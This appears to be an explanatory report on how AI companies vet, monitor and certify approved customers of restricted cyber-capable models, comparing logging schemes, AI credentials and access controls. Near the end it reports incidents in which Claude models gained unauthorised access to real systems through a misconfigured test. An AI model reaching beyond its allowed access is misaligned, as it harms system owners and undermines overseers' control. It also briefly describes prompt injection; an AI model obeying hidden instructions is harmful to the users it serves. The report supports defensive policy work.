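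Human review matters because most flags may be false alarms. Suppose thieves have stolen the logins of 5 of 1,000 approved customers, and the system flags 80% of the stolen accounts and 2% of the others (these figures are invented). It will correctly flag 4 accounts and wrongly flag about 20. An AI company that cut off all 24 without reviewing them would interrupt about 20 honest security teams, perhaps in the middle of an incident. False alarms are especially likely among red teams, whose permitted work resembles an attack.

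If a reviewer confirms misuse, the AI company can narrow or withdraw access, and this takes effect immediately if the model runs on the company's own servers. But the company cannot take back an exploit that the model has already written. The system may also fail to detect an attacker who spreads the work over several months, because too little of the activity falls within any 30-day period.

**The loss of confidentiality** is considerable. Many businesses had bought AI services with zero data retention, under which the provider discards each prompt and answer after processing it. A bank's red team might send Claude a list of unrepaired flaws in the bank's payment system, and any stored copy of that list could be stolen. Law firms and drug companies also have rules about who may read their files. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data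 logs* (2026), Anthropic expected its 30-day retention rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors did not follow, but considered the rule essential.

Both companies have since looked for ways to monitor customers without reading their conversations. Anthropic designed its version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a customer can store the records in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems look for misuse and signs of stolen credentials, and send any flags to the customer. Anthropic's employees don't need to review them.

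Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer then has to staff the queue of alerts. The cloud provider also charges the customer for storage. A large bank already has a team to review alerts, but a small software company might leave them unread.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system that differs in what the AI company learns. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to act against the account, and a customer who objects can share the conversation as evidence. OpenAI also reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero data retention.

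When an employee's login is stolen, the customer is the best party to alert, because it can ask the employee whether they made the requests. But if the customer is a front company, alerting only the customer warns the attacker. Anthropic's announcement does not explain what would happen if a customer ignored serious flags. The risk is small with the banks that helped design the system, but would grow if Anthropic extended the arrangement to little-known applicants. OpenAI's limited signal is more useful here, although a category and severity rating are weak evidence for ending a contract.

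### Do the new AI credentials cover misuse?

SOC 2 and ISO 27001 cover little of what people do with AI models, so an AI company might look to credentials made for AI. These mostly assess organisations that build or offer AI systems, but an applicant for a restricted model usually only uses someone else's.

| Credential | What it examines | Who examines it | Does it cover a customer's misuse of a model? |
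|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages the AI it develops or uses | A certification body, which may be accredited | Partly: the organisation should have a process for responsible use |
| SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | General security controls, plus the behaviour of a particular AI agent | An audit firm; AIUC runs the technical tests | Mostly no: it covers misuse of the applicant's own agent |
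| Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix | Controls on AI services and applications | The organisation itself or an auditor | Mostly no: it covers misuse by users of the applicant's own product |

ISO/IEC 42001 comes closest, because it applies to organisations that use AI as well as those that develop it. An auditor might ask a bank who is allowed to use Claude, for what purposes, and who considered the possible harm to outsiders. An AI company could usefully ask the same questions. But like ISO 27001, the standard is about management, so the auditor checks that the bank has a process and follows it, and doesn't check what a tester asks Claude to do.

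In 2025 a startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, counts more than 50 controls in six areas. An audit firm collects evidence once a year, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter. KPMG (2026) reports that one of its own platforms underwent more than 900 of these tests, including attempts at prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

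In October 2026 the AICPA joined AIUC in offering what they call an assurance certification, which combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). They claim it is the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026).

Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, questions how independent AIUC-1 is. AIUC writes the framework, approves the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. The applicant chooses its auditor and decides which agent to certify. AIUC's founders reply that they have reason to be strict because their insurance business would lose money on bad agents. This is a fair answer for losses that the insurance covers, but the policy might not cover an attack on a hospital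 that has no contract with the certified company.

Even a thorough AIUC-1 test would mainly show whether outsiders could misuse the applicant's agent, not whether the applicant's own staff intended to attack someone. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy requirements in Safety and Society, the two of AIUC-1's six areas that sound as if they might cover misuse, and recommends asking what the testers did.

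The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is a list of controls with instructions for auditors. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) covers companies that build applications on AI models. It tells auditors to check whether security tests include simulated misuse and whether the company measures signs of abuse, such as rejected prompts. It also tells them to check that the company has defined what each agent may do and which services it can reach. Its instruction to find out whether the audit's scope included risks specific to AI would be useful to any AI company that receives a SOC 2 report or ISO 27001 certificate.

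AIUC-1 and the AI Controls Matrix are therefore most relevant to security firms that build a restricted model into a product. If the product reads a malicious file and follows instructions hidden in it, an outsider gains some control of the model through an approved customer. A prompt injection test checks for this directly. The test is mostly irrelevant to a bank's red team that types its own requests, unless the team also runs agents that read untrusted files.

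### Which checks cover which risks?

An approved customer can become a weak point if someone steals a login, an employee is dishonest, access passes to outsiders, or the customer itself has a criminal purpose. The ratings below are judgements about how well each kind of check works against these four risks when an AI company carries it out properly.

| Risk | Declared | Audited | Enforced | Observed |
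|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen account or key | Weak: staff may not follow the stated rule | Fair, if the audit covered the accounts used for the model | Strong: hardware keys, short-lived credentials, allowlists | Fair: sudden changes in place, time or type of work |
| Insider misuse | Weak: the insider may ignore the policy | Fair: background checks and reviews of who has access | Weak: the insider has a valid login and the right device | Fair: requests unrelated to the person's job |
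| Access passes to a third party | Fair: a broken promise gives the AI company grounds to act | Weak: audits concentrate on outsiders who could harm the customer | Fair: limits on users and networks | Fair: one account with the workload of several people |
| Front company | None: the applicant will lie | Weak: a well-run front could pass | None: criminals can buy hardware keys | Fair: harmful requests, but only after admission |

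Enforcement and observation together cover more than any other pair. Enforced controls stop most thieves before they reach the model, and observation gives some protection against the three risks that enforcement handles poorly or only in part. An audit plus enforced controls, for example, does almost nothing to stop a front company once it has access.

An audit helps most against insider misuse, because an auditor can check facts that the AI company cannot observe through its platform, such as whether managers really carried out background checks. If a declaration proves false, the AI company has a legal basis for ending access. Audits and declarations are more valuable when the company uses them to cover what it cannot enforce or observe itself.

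None of the four works well against a front company when it first applies. A reviewer still has to check the company's registration, owners and references before the applicant gets a login.

### Approved customers may still be unprepared

*The waitlist is not the control* (Kale, 2026), an opinion piece, argues that "vendor admission is not enterprise readiness for cyber AI". There are good reasons to agree. When an AI company approves a hospital, it has decided that the hospital is unlikely to cause serious harm to others, but not whether the hospital can use a powerful attack tool on its own network without breaking something.

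Even the developers make mistakes with these models. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Its September assessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, explained that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the tests to the internet. A customer with less experience could easily make the same error, even if all its users were honest and all its logins were secure.

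A customer therefore needs some controls that its AI company cannot provide. It has to decide which systems the model may access, block access to all the others, and name a person who can stop a test at any hour. It also needs enough engineers to fix the flaws the model finds. If a utility scans its software and finds 400 flaws but can fix only ten a month, it will have a long list of unfixed flaws that would help an attacker.

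The AI company can make careful use easier. Anthropic advises approved organisations to treat each tier as privileged access and keep it in a separate workspace, role or cloud account. It recommends giving Red Team Access only to the testers, and Defense Access only to the rest of the security team and others who do security work. OpenAI takes a similar precaution with individual requests to GPT-6.1 Terra, one of its general-purpose models. An approved customer's request gets the standard safeguards unless the customer explicitly asks for the relaxed ones, so a program that isn't meant for hacking keeps its normal limits.
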